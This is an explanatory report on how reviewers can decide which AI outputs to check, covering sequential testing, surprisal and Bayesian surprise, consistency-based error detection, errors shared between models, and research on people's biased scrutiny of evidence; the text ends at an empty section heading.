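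In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, a method for deciding when to stop collecting observations. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. After each observation, the tester adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running total. When the total rises above an upper boundary or falls below a lower one, the tester stops and decides. Logarithms are convenient because independent likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add.

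For a single output, the reviewer can start from the prior odds and stop once the odds are high enough to accept. The number of passed checks needed is at least

log(required odds / prior odds) / log(likelihood ratio of a pass)

rounded up to a whole number. The firm's threshold of 0.9 corresponds to required odds of 9 to 1. If the prior odds are 1 to 9, one pass raises them to 10 to 9, and a second raises them to 100 to 9, or about 11 to 1. Two checks are enough. If the prior odds are 1 to 999, the reviewer needs four.

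Suppose one of 1,000 claims is correct and each check removes nine in ten of the wrong ones. About 100 of the 999 wrong claims pass the first check, 10 pass the second and one passes the third, which leaves the reviewer with one correct claim and about one wrong one. A fourth check raises the odds that a remaining claim is correct to about 10 to 1.

The second claim's prior odds were 111 times worse than the first's, but it needs only twice as many checks. With checks this good, a claim that is ten times less likely needs about one more check, and a claim with prior odds of one to 999,999 would need only seven.

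The calculation gives the number of checks a claim must pass before the firm accepts it, but those checks may not be worth running. Screening the 1,000 claims would take about 1,114 checks, because most of the wrong claims fail the first one. At $20 each, the checks would cost about $22,000 to find one correct summary that the firm could replace for $100.

### Checks that miss the same errors

Adding up logarithms is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that a wrong output that passes one check is no more likely than any other wrong output to pass the next. Checks of the same kind are rarely independent, because they tend to miss the same errors, as two copies of one accounting program would.

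Suppose the check still passes one wrong output in ten, but half of the wrong outputs it passes have a fault it can't detect. Of 1,000 wrong outputs, 100 pass the first time. The 50 with the undetectable fault pass every repeat of the check, while nearly all of the other 50 fail the second time. The first pass has a likelihood ratio of 10. Two passes together have a ratio of 19 instead of 100, and no number of passes can bring it above 20.

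A reviewer who doesn't know about the fault will think that four passes raise the probability that the claim is correct to 91%, starting from prior odds of 1 to 999. The real figure is 2%, and a hundred more passes wouldn't change it. Even with prior odds of 1 to 9, no number of passes can raise the probability above 69%, so the output should never reach the firm's threshold. The reviewer needs a different kind of check, such as ringing the company's finance director, to catch the errors the first kind misses.

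Lack of independence between checks does the most damage for surprising claims, because they need the most checks. If an output is already 85% likely to be correct, a reviewer needs only one pass, so it doesn't matter whether a second would be independent.

### Policies based on confidence

Several papers from 2026 propose policies for rationing checks on AI outputs or model how people ration them. In all of them, checking depends on a verifier's confidence, the difficulty of the question or the AI's error rate, rather than on how surprising the output is. Liang's model comes closest to using surprise. It counts a decision as novel if the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants, but novelty affects how much the person has to explain, not how much they have to check.

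*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy closest to the table above. It assumes that a user has a cheap automatic check, which scores an answer between 0 and 1, and an expensive one, such as a careful reading by an expert, which settles whether the answer is correct. The paper proves that if the scores are calibrated, so that answers scoring 0.7 are right 70% of the time, the best policy needs only two cut-offs. The user rejects answers that score below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one, and uses the expensive check on the rest. With weights that match the firm's invented costs, the cut-offs are the same 0.2 and 0.978.

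Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 60% of answers are right, a program that gave every answer a score of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to check. The scores also need to be near 0 or 1 much of the time, a property Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

A measure of surprise could in principle serve as the low-effort score, but somebody would first have to find out how often outputs at each level of surprise are correct, and the answer would depend on the kind of output. The report of the winning lottery number was almost certainly right, while the report of the flagged loan file was almost certainly wrong, even though both were improbable.

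In practice, users don't know whether a score is calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that works without calibration. It adjusts the two cut-offs as the results of thorough checks come in. It also picks a few answers at random for thorough checking, even when the score is confidently high or low. Without these random checks, if the score were too high for wrong answers, the algorithm would accept them indefinitely and get no evidence of the error. The guarantee on error rates also weakens as the random checks become rarer. Surprise-triggered checking needs random checks too, because it could otherwise keep missing wrong answers that don't seem surprising.

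The researchers tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles that a language model filled in one digit at a time. With a thorough check on every digit, the model solved 44.2% of the puzzles and used 5.32 checks per puzzle. With the algorithm, it solved 43.1% and used 2.87 thorough checks, 46% fewer. With only the quick check, it solved 33.6%. The reduction was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the quick check's scores were less decisive. The algorithm got 60% of those right with 2 thorough checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

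These are respectable savings, but the guarantee covers only the average over all answers. The algorithm uses only the score, not the subject of the question, so it could meet its overall target while accepting far too many wrong answers on one subject. A firm that used it for company accounts would need to look separately at the kinds of summary where mistakes do the most harm.

### Policies for many outputs at once

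A reviewer who only wants to measure how good a system is overall doesn't need a verdict on every output. Ham and colleagues consider a company that wants to know, for example, whether 10% or 20% of its model's responses break a safety policy. For each response, the company can ask a cheap AI judge, ask a human, or ask the judge first and then decide whether to ask a human too. Their method adds up the evidence as in Wald's test and stops when there is enough. The cost of the best possible method grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy, so cutting the permitted error rate from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles the cost.

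A human label adds only the information that the judge's opinion left out. In the paper's simulations, the judge was right 80% of the time overall. Its reports of a violation were right between 31% and 50% of the time, depending on which of the two possible violation rates was true, while its reports of no violation were right at least 94% of the time. By the paper's formula, a human label gives the company roughly five to seven times as much information after a reported violation as after a reported pass. The policy would therefore favour human checks on the rarer and more surprising report here, but only because that report is less certain.

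Using both humans and the judge cost up to 36% less than using only the cheaper of the two when the researchers varied the price of human labels, and up to 39% less when they varied the required accuracy. Combining them helped most when human labels were neither very cheap nor very expensive. The results assume that the responses are independent of one another and that humans are always right. The main version also assumes that the company knows the judge's error rates in advance, though another version estimates them from a pilot sample. Even if these assumptions hold, the company learns only about the overall share of violations and may not know whether a particular response was safe.

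Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a fixed budget of human answers among many questions, such as those in a survey where an AI predicts what each person will say. They define a question's difficulty as the variance that remains in the human answers after making the best use of the AI's predictions. If question *q* has importance *w*, difficulty *A* and a cost of *c* per human answer, the error in its estimate falls in proportion to *A* divided by the number of answers, and the best number of answers is proportional to

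√(*wA* / *c*)

In one of their examples, two questions have difficulties of 4 and 1 and are otherwise the same. If each already has 10 human answers, one more would reduce the squared error by about 0.04 on the harder question and 0.01 on the easier one. The next answer should go to the harder question, which should end up with twice as many answers as the easier one.

Difficulty in this sense can be very different from surprise. An AI that overstated everyone's answer by exactly two points would look badly wrong to anyone who knew the subject. But the question would have low difficulty, because a few human answers would reveal the error and subtracting two points would correct it everywhere. If the AI's errors instead varied unpredictably from person to person, the question could have high difficulty even though the AI's average looked reasonable.

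Since nobody knows the difficulties in advance, the researchers' policy estimates them from the human answers as they arrive. In simulations with 100 questions, it needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers than an equal division to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, it needed at most 4.5% fewer. With fewer than about 1,650 answers in total, or 24 per question, dividing them equally was more accurate.

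That failure came mainly from yes-or-no questions. If the first few people happened to agree, the question looked easy, and the policy collected few further answers even though its estimate was still wrong. Equal division did better at this stage because it kept collecting answers to questions that seemed settled. Any policy that learns where to look can run the same risk, as can a reviewer who stops checking one kind of summary after a few correct examples.

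### When the checker doesn't pay for the mistakes

All these calculations assume that the person deciding whether to check cares about all the harm an error would do. Employees often don't, because most of the harm falls on their employer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI, or pass it to an AI and check the result, and who chooses whichever is best for themselves. Checking harder catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort is more burdensome than the last and catches fewer additional errors. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand.

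In their main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer bears 30% of the worker's cost of effort. If doing the task by hand takes 2 units of effort, catching every AI error would be worth about 3 units per task to the worker and about 6.6 to the employer, before subtracting the effort of checking. If thorough checking took 4 units of effort, the worker wouldn't do it, although the employer would gain from it.

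Better AI can make this worse. Suppose the worker can't spot the AI's errors and succeeds 75% of the time by hand. If the AI succeeded only 55% of the time, handing over the task would save the worker 2 units of effort but lose 2.8 units through extra failures, so the worker would do it by hand. At 65%, the extra failures lose the worker only 1.4 units, so the worker hands the task over. The success rate therefore drops from 75% to 65%, leaving the employer 2 units worse off per task. Huang and colleagues show more generally that small changes in ability can switch a worker abruptly from working by hand to delegating without any checks. The worker in their model is fully rational, so telling people not to trust AI too much wouldn't solve the problem. Rewarding workers for checks that the employer can observe increases checking in the model, though the reward costs the employer money.

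In this model, how much a worker checks depends on the AI's average error rate, the stakes and the worker's skill. The worker puts the same effort into checking every output of a given kind, even one that seems strange. This is a limitation, because a real worker would probably notice a revenue figure that had tripled. The model is more convincing for outputs that don't stand out.

Huang and colleagues used existing data on clinicians reading chest X-rays to show how an employer might estimate the model's quantities. One clinician read 38 cases both with and without an AI's help, and a reading counted as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded on 44.7% of cases alone, the AI on 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI on 39.5%. Each case took about a third less time with the AI. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician spent most of the AI-assisted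 time checking but caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The researchers present the exercise as an illustration, and one person's 38 cases can't establish that AI help generally makes clinicians worse. But if the 9% is even roughly right, the time a person spends checking is a poor measure of how much the check is worth.

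## How surprise is measured and whose expectations count

To check its most surprising summaries most closely, the investment firm first has to choose whose expectations to compare them with. In an invented example, the firm's assistant wrongly reports that a ferry company's revenue rose 56% last year. The company changed the end of its financial year, so its latest accounts cover 18 months, and the assistant compared them with accounts for the previous 12. Revenue per month rose only 4%.

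*Surprisal* turns an expectation into a number. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a stated model gave to an output, and the model can be as simple as one person's written forecast:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An output with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit, so a one-in-a-thousand output has about 10 bits.

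The firm must also decide how precisely to describe an output, because a rise of exactly 56% is far less probable than a rise of at least 50%. Suppose it asks how probable it was that the output would report a rise of at least 50%. The table shows this probability under five reference expectations, using invented numbers.

| Reference expectation | Source of the probability | Probability | Surprisal |
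|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reviewer | Her forecast before reading the summary | 2% | 5.6 bits |
| Panel of experts | Average forecast of three shipping analysts | 40% | 1.3 bits |
| Record of past outputs | 100 of the assistant's last 2,000 summaries reported such a rise | 5% | 4.3 bits |
| The model's own probabilities | 19 of 20 repeat runs reported such a rise | 95% | 0.1 bits |
| A second model | 5 of its 20 runs on the same accounts reported such a rise | 25% | 2 bits |

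If the firm checked every summary above 4 bits, it would catch this mistake only if it used the reviewer or the record. That doesn't make the reviewer the best choice in general, because if the ferry company really had grown by 56%, using the panel's forecast would have avoided a needless check.

The reviewer's forecast takes only a few seconds, but she has to write it down before she reads the summary. Foster and Keane, in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, review research on hindsight bias, people's tendency to think, once they know something happened, that it was more foreseeable than it was. If the reviewer tries to recall her expectations afterwards, she may wrongly believe that she expected the figure all along. Even an honest forecast won't help her catch an error that agrees with what she already believes.

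A panel is the most expensive option. Three analysts who spent ten minutes each on the ferry company would probably cost more than the $20 check itself, so a panel makes more sense when one forecast can serve for hundreds of similar outputs. Experts can also all miss an error that fits a belief common in their field. These analysts knew that the company had opened new routes and expected strong growth, so the wrong figure didn't surprise them. Averaging their forecasts can also hide a useful warning. If the three forecasts were 70%, 40% and 10%, the average would give a surprisal of 1.3 bits, although the most doubtful analyst's was 3.3 bits.

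Somebody has to sort past outputs into comparable groups before the record can be used, but each new comparison then takes almost no effort. The record contains what the assistant reported, which may be wrong. If the assistant had been mishandling 18-month accounts for years, large rises would be common in its past summaries and another one would look ordinary. Comparisons with the record will also flag correct summaries of unusual companies.

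Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and some providers disclose the probability that the model gave to each one, possibly for free. The total of the tokens' surprisals is a poor guide to error, because a long answer gets a high total even if it is sound, and a model can put one fact in many different words. The firm can instead run the model again and count how often the same answer comes back, as in the table, but 20 repeats cost about 20 times as much as the original summary. Both methods will miss errors that the model makes confidently every time.

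A second model costs about as much to run as the first, and it misses the errors that both models make. Its 2 bits also mean something different from the reviewer's 5.6, because she made her forecast without seeing the accounts, while the second model had the same accounts as the assistant. The second model contradicted the summary in 15 of 20 runs, which is good evidence of a mistake even though the surprisal is low, so the firm shouldn't apply one threshold to all five measures.

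### Improbable outputs and changed beliefs

High surprisal isn't always a reason for doubt. The last three digits of the earlier revenue figure, $48,316,207, had about a one in 1,000 chance of being 207, so they alone have a surprisal of 10 bits.

Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define surprise by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs, however rare the observation is. Baldi and Itti (2010), in *Of bits and wows*, measure the change by the relative entropy between the beliefs before and after, also known as the divergence between them. For a list of hypotheses *h*, one standard form is

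Bayesian surprise = sum over *h* of P(*h* given output) × log₂[P(*h* given output) / P(*h*)]

The earlier example of a possibly faulty program that reads accounts shows the difference. The program had a 5.9% chance of reporting that revenue had tripled, so its report had a surprisal of 4.1 bits. The report lowered the reviewer's confidence that the program was sound from 90% to 15.3%. The Bayesian surprise is

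0.153 × log₂(0.153/0.9) + 0.847 × log₂(0.847/0.1) ≈ 2.2 bits

A sound program and a faulty one would be equally likely to produce the three digits, so seeing them doesn't change the reviewer's beliefs, and their Bayesian surprise is zero. Only the tripling has any Bayesian surprise, even though the digits have far higher surprisal.

Calculated this way, Bayesian surprise can't exceed surprisal. The difference is the surprisal the output would still have had if the reviewer had already known which hypothesis was true, averaged over the hypotheses using her updated beliefs as weights. For the tripling, that average is 1.9 bits, the difference between a surprisal of 4.1 bits and a Bayesian surprise of 2.2 bits. For the digits, it is the full 10 bits of surprisal.

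The answer also depends on which beliefs the reviewer measures. After the same report, her probability that revenue had tripled rose from 1% to 16%, a Bayesian surprise of only about 0.4 bits. She learned much more about the program than about the company. An investor looking for news would care about the company, but a reviewer deciding what to check should measure the change in her beliefs about the program. Otherwise, she would check the most informative reports most, even if they gave her no reason to suspect a fault.

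Bayesian surprise is seriously limited for this purpose because somebody has to list the hypotheses first. A reviewer who had never considered that the financial year might have changed could not calculate how far the ferry report moved her belief that it had.

### When the model behind the expectation breaks down

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, argue that this problem affects many real surprises. For example, nobody is weighing hypotheses about bricks before one comes through the window. In their view, surprise signals that the model a person was using to work out probabilities has broken down, and the person can tell because they see a pattern where the model predicts only noise.

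They compare an irregular sequence of 30 coin flips with a run of 30 zeros. Each has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰ and so a surprisal of 30 bits. But nobody can describe the irregular sequence more briefly than by writing it out, whereas "print thirty zeros" describes the other in 18 characters. They define surprise as the difference between the two lengths:

randomness deficiency = surprisal − length of the shortest description

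In a simplified count, the difference is about zero for the irregular sequence and 30 − 18 = 12 for the zeros. The same reasoning explains why a commission investigated the Bulgarian lottery in 2009 after it drew the same six numbers twice in a row. A repeat was as probable as any other particular second draw, but it was much easier to describe.

This measure could catch errors in an AI output even when no single part is improbable. Suppose a summary lists a company's revenue for each of 12 months, and every figure ends in a 7. A reviewer would have no reason to question any single figure, but the pattern suggests the assistant made them up. A broken pattern can also be surprising, as in Maguire and colleagues' example of the numbers 1 to 7 followed by 86. A 56% rise after ten years of growth near 4% would be surprising for the same reason.

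No computer program can find the shortest description of every possible sequence, so the researchers wrote a simple compression scheme and tested it on lottery numbers. They showed 130 students five sets of six numbers, one of which came from a real ticket, and then did the same with a second ticket. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time, but 64% of the students identified the first ticket and 66% the second. However, the researchers had selected the other sets to be more compressible than the real ticket, so those sets weren't typical random draws, and students could succeed by choosing the set with the least pattern. The experiment is good evidence that people treat patterns as a sign of a non-random source, but it didn't test whether patterns lead them to errors.

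Maguire and colleagues regard their approach and Baldi and Itti's as equivalent in the limit. They recommend their own when someone has noticed that something is wrong but can't yet explain it.

Explanations have a strong influence on how surprised people feel. Maguire, Maguire and Keane argue in *Making Sense of Surprise* that an event is surprising if it is hard to fit into a person's picture of the situation. They told students either that it rains one day a week or that high pressure would bring clear, sunny days. The students thought rain the next day was about equally likely in both cases (15% and 16%), but on a seven-point scale of surprise they rated it 2.6 in the first case and 5.2 in the second. These averages exclude the 27% of students whose probability estimates suggested they had misunderstood the question.

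In another experiment, students read about unexpected events, such as an alarm clock failing to ring. Their average surprise rating fell from 4.95 to 4.46 when the description included a cause, such as a power cut. This is poor probabilistic reasoning, because a power cut and a silent alarm can't be more likely together than a silent alarm alone. Having students come up with a cause themselves made no reliable difference to their ratings.

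AI systems often supply causes without being asked. If the assistant had written that ferry revenue rose 56% because the company opened two new routes, the reviewer might well have been less surprised, but she would have had two claims to check instead of one. The effect in the experiment was modest, at half a point out of seven, but it is still a reason to ask reviewers for a forecast instead of relying on how surprising they find a finished summary.

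### What a reviewer ought to have expected

A reviewer's honest forecast can still be a bad one. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman distinguish what people expected from what they ought to have expected. In one of their examples, a man comes home on his birthday and sees his friends' bicycles outside the building. He should realise a party is waiting. If he doesn't, the party will surprise him, but his surprise won't be "fitting", their word for an emotion that its object merits.

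A poorly informed reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. She may be surprised by a jump in revenue that she should have expected because the company had announced a merger, and the firm then wastes a check. She may also fail to be surprised when she should be. Foster and Keane retell a story about two friends watching American football, in which the novice sees nothing odd about an early punt until the expert explains why it is strange. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't know that supermarkets usually keep only a few percent of their revenue as profit won't question a summary that gives one a 30% margin. This second mistake does more harm, and the firm is less likely to learn from it because nobody looks at the summary again.

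The firm would therefore do better to ask what a well-informed reviewer would have expected. Auditors do something like this when they build an expected figure from budgets and earlier years. But forming that expectation takes work, and a reviewer who researched the ferry company enough to learn about its new financial year would already have done most of the check. A realistic compromise is a short list of facts to look up before reading each summary, such as the company's growth in earlier years, any mergers and the period the accounts cover.

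Baras and Na'aman think that surprise is fitting only when a person didn't expect something and also had no good reason to expect it. In their example, a man has a baseless hunch that he will run into a childhood friend, and then does. They say it wouldn't be fitting for him to be surprised, because he expected to see her. That may be right about surprise as an emotion, but it would be a bad rule for checking. If a reviewer had a baseless hunch that revenue would triple, a summary reporting that it had tripled would need just as much checking as it would without the hunch. The amount of checking should depend only on whether there was good reason to expect the output.

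They also argue that a surprising fact must be significant as well as unexpected. Nobody could have predicted that a tree would have exactly 10,581 leaves, but the number doesn't merit surprise. A couple's lottery win merits surprise from their friends but not from strangers. A fact can be significant because it affects something a person values, matters morally, gives someone reason to revise important beliefs, or has a striking aesthetic quality, as an unlikely coincidence may. Their account differs from Horwich's, in which surprise depends only on probabilities and rival explanations.

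Baras and Na'aman defend people who are more surprised by coincidences in their own lives than in other people's, on the grounds that their own lives matter more to them. If they are right, a reviewer's sense of surprise already includes some of the stakes. A firm that ranked summaries by how surprising they felt, and then moved the high-stakes ones up the list, would count the stakes twice. It might also count the wrong stakes, because a private person can reasonably be more surprised by what matters to them, but a reviewer is supposed to be protecting the client.

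They also don't say how to weigh significance against unexpectedness. They ask whether it is more surprising to win €1,000,000 in a lottery with a thousand tickets or €1,000 in one with a million tickets, but don't answer. A checking rule can avoid the question by using unexpectedness only to estimate the probability of an error, because the formula for the value of a check already includes the stakes. The firm should therefore ask its reviewers what they expected and, as a separate question, how much damage an error would do.

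Philosophers disagree about whether surprise calls for investigation. Martin Smith argued in 2017 that surprise at an event is rational exactly when the event requires investigation and explanation. He concluded that 92 heads in a row from a fair coin wouldn't be surprising. Baras and Na'aman reply that someone who wins a million dollars in a million-ticket lottery is right to be surprised even if there is nothing to investigate.

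Smith defines surprise as meaning that there is something to investigate, so by definition people should investigate whatever rightly surprises them. This definition doesn't help a reviewer find the outputs that need investigating. On Baras and Na'aman's view, surprising outputs might be wrong no more often than others. On either view, the firm needs evidence that its measure of surprise identifies errors.

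### Do the measures find errors?

Most of the recent evidence concerns whether a model answers the same question consistently. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Nature* how to detect false answers with semantic entropy, which later work has used as a standard comparison. To calculate it, researchers put the same question to a model several times, group the answers by meaning and take the average surprisal of the groups. High entropy suggests that the answer is a guess. If eight of ten answers mean one thing and two mean another, the semantic entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. If all ten mean the same, it is zero.

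Researchers usually score such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. For each question, it compared the model's main answer with 15 random samples. When a model's wrong answers varied, semantic entropy detected them well, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. When the model gave the same wrong answer every time, AUROCs fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse.

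That collapse is almost true by definition, because an answer that never varies has an entropy of zero. Other signals got worse too, which is more worrying. The probability that the model gave to its own answer had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.86 for the varying errors but only 0.46 to 0.63 for the repeated ones. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more.

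*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined the same weakness on harder questions. The study collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, asking each question 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA entries, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when told to reason step by step, but 28% of its consistent answers were still wrong.

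The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which model versions they used. Ding later reran 48 of the questions with known versions. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the mini model did (89% against 82% on average), although both were right 48% of the time. Some of the agreement came from a tendency to choose options in certain positions, regardless of their content. Even so, agreement was weakly associated with correctness for every model and question set, so it is better than no signal.

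GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied the effect of reasoning with Qwen3 models, which let users turn it on or off within the same model. He tested versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, sampling eight answers to each question. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. On the mathematics set MATH-500, for example, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. Reasoning also made errors much rarer, but those that remained were harder to detect from disagreement between answers.

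Agreement was still a strong signal in this study. With reasoning on, its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.92 for the smaller model and 0.94 for the larger one, and on the other four sets it was 0.81 and 0.83. All four figures were slightly higher with reasoning off.

These good results are compatible with the bad ones in Tan and colleagues' study, because an AUROC is an average over all the errors in a test. Suppose 80% of a model's errors vary and 20% repeat, and a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on the errors that vary and 0.45 on those that repeat. Its overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 0.85. A customer who saw only the 0.85 would think the detector was good, even though it was useless for a fifth of the errors.

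A signal's meaning can also change with the model's settings. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was correct. For the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability on the answer itself raised the predicted chance that it was correct when reasoning was off, but lowered it when reasoning was on. He suggests that the answer is already settled by the time a reasoning model writes it, so the probability reflects this more than the chance of being right. The evidence for this is limited, because the reversal didn't occur in the larger model, and a signal that predicts correct answers on its own can still get a negative weight in a formula if it overlaps with the other signals.

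Longer answers were more often wrong, which made length one of the better signals of error, though it has no obvious connection to surprise. Length alone had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.97 on the mathematics questions, but only 0.52 to 0.80 on the multiple-choice ones. Any measure of surprise should at least predict errors better than length does.

Even a signal that ranks answers well may not improve decisions. Althoubi gave more confident answers more weight in a vote, across 280 combinations of method, model and question set. None was significantly better than choosing the most common answer. Ding used confidence to decide which of three models should answer each question, and got 36% right, compared with 40% for always using the middle model. A firm should therefore test a surprise measure by comparing how many errors its reviewers find using the measure with how many they find in the same number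 of random checks. It should repeat the test when it changes models, because Althoubi found that confidence scores fitted to one family of models could be badly calibrated for another.

### Errors that two models share

A second model can catch some of the errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. They then had a second model read the first model's answers, and trained a classifier on the internal states of both. A classifier that used only the first model's states detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. Adding the second model's states raised this to between 0.79 and 0.88.

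Other results are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models from different companies.

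Random choice underestimates how often people answering independently would pick the same wrong option, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But whether the models share training data or a natural misconception, the second won't contradict the first, so the reviewer has the same problem.

The 60% and the 9.6% aren't directly comparable. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right and had models answer in their own words. To estimate the share of the first model's errors that a second model would miss, a firm has to multiply the probability that the second model is also wrong by the probability that the two wrong answers match. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong (an invented figure), and their wrong answers match 60% of the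 time, it repeats 30% of the first model's errors and contradicts the other 70%. Disagreement is therefore a useful reason to check an answer, but if an error would be expensive, the models' agreement is a poor reason to accept one.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

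Given these figures, the other models may be more useful for flagging answers to check. The majority was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, but all 15 models were wrong together on at most 1.6%, so at least one model dissented almost every time the majority was wrong. A firm that checked every answer with a dissenter would miss very few errors, but it might have to check most of the questions, because one weak model is enough to trigger a check. Dropping the weak models would reduce the number of checks, but the remaining accurate models would be the most likely to share errors.

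Shared errors also distort measurements of a model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company to mark other models' answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. They recommend using questions with known answers to measure the error for each pair of judge and model. A firm that uses a second model as its reference expectation needs the same test. Without it, the firm can't tell whether the two models agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes.

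## What experiments show about which AI outputs people check

Without a tested measure of surprise, a firm must let its reviewers decide which outputs look odd enough to check. Psychologists studied similar choices long before AI assistants existed and found that people look hardest at conclusions they dislike or disagree with, which aren't always the ones most likely to be wrong.

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez asked people to test their own saliva for a made-up enzyme deficiency. The test supposedly took between 10 seconds and two minutes. According to a summary in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), people who thought the result showed a deficiency waited about 30 seconds longer before deciding that the test had finished than people who thought it showed good health. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more alternative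 explanations for the result. In another of Ditto and Lopez's experiments, people learned about a student by turning over cards. Decision Science News reports that they kept going when they hoped to find something nice to say about him, but stopped after a few cards if they disliked him.

Edwards and Smith wanted to know what people do with the extra time. They asked students at the University of Michigan for their opinions on 45 topics, and several weeks later 54 of them read short arguments about seven of these topics, including abortion and the death penalty. Each student read one argument for each side of each issue and rated how well its conclusion followed from its premise. The instructions stressed that this was different from agreeing with the conclusion. On five of the seven issues, students with strong views took significantly longer to read the argument against their side than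 the one supporting it, and generally rated the opposing argument about half as strong. Across all the students, each side's arguments averaged 3.5 or 3.6 out of 7, so the two sides' arguments were about equally good.

The students then spent three minutes writing down their thoughts about one conclusion from each issue. On the same five issues, those who disagreed with a conclusion wrote more objections to it than those who agreed. Edwards and Smith also found that people who read for longer wrote down more thoughts, which suggests that much of the extra time went into looking for faults, though students may also have read their own side's arguments faster because they had heard them before. In a second experiment, people who felt strongly about an issue showed more bias and were more likely to repeat one objection in different words.

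Nothing in these arguments was unexpected. Edwards and Smith say that a challenge to a strong belief, not a failed prediction, triggered the scrutiny. A reviewer who feels that a summary needs a second look may therefore be reacting to disagreement rather than surprise. If she hopes to recommend a company, she might go back to its accounts when a summary reports that revenue fell by 4% but accept one that reports a 4% rise, even if both are equally likely to be wrong.

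### Scientists judging other people's studies

Scientific training doesn't remove the bias. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, ran a laboratory experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and a survey of working scientists. Both groups rated research reports as higher quality when the reports agreed with what they already believed. Among the graduate students, the size of the effect depended on how strong those beliefs were.

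According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013), a blogger's account of the paper, Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists, of whom 38% (about 74) replied, and 131 sceptics, of whom 30% (about 39) replied. Each respondent evaluated an invented but realistic report of a ganzfeld experiment, a test of telepathy in which a "receiver" tries to identify what a "sender" in another place is looking at. Koehler varied whether the result supported telepathy and whether the methods were good, for example in how the experimenters randomised the pictures and kept the two people apart. Both groups favoured reports that supported their beliefs. The sceptics did so more, although the difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

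Most of their written comments were negative, and the well-designed studies didn't get significantly fewer negative comments than the poor ones. The sceptics criticised the good design less than the bad one, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally. The sceptics therefore seem to have noticed good methods, even though the studies' results affected the marks they gave.

This happens even when people have no cause to defend. Masnick and Zimmerman's *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief* describes an experiment in which 94 people said what they thought a study would find before they read about it. Those whose belief the study confirmed rated its methods more highly and found its results more obvious, important and interesting. This experiment comes closer to measuring surprise than the Michigan one did, because people had said in advance which result they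 expected. It also complicates the advice to write down a forecast before reading an AI's summary. The forecast stops a reviewer from misremembering what she expected, but it doesn't stop her from being too easily satisfied when the summary matches it.

### When extra scrutiny is reasonable

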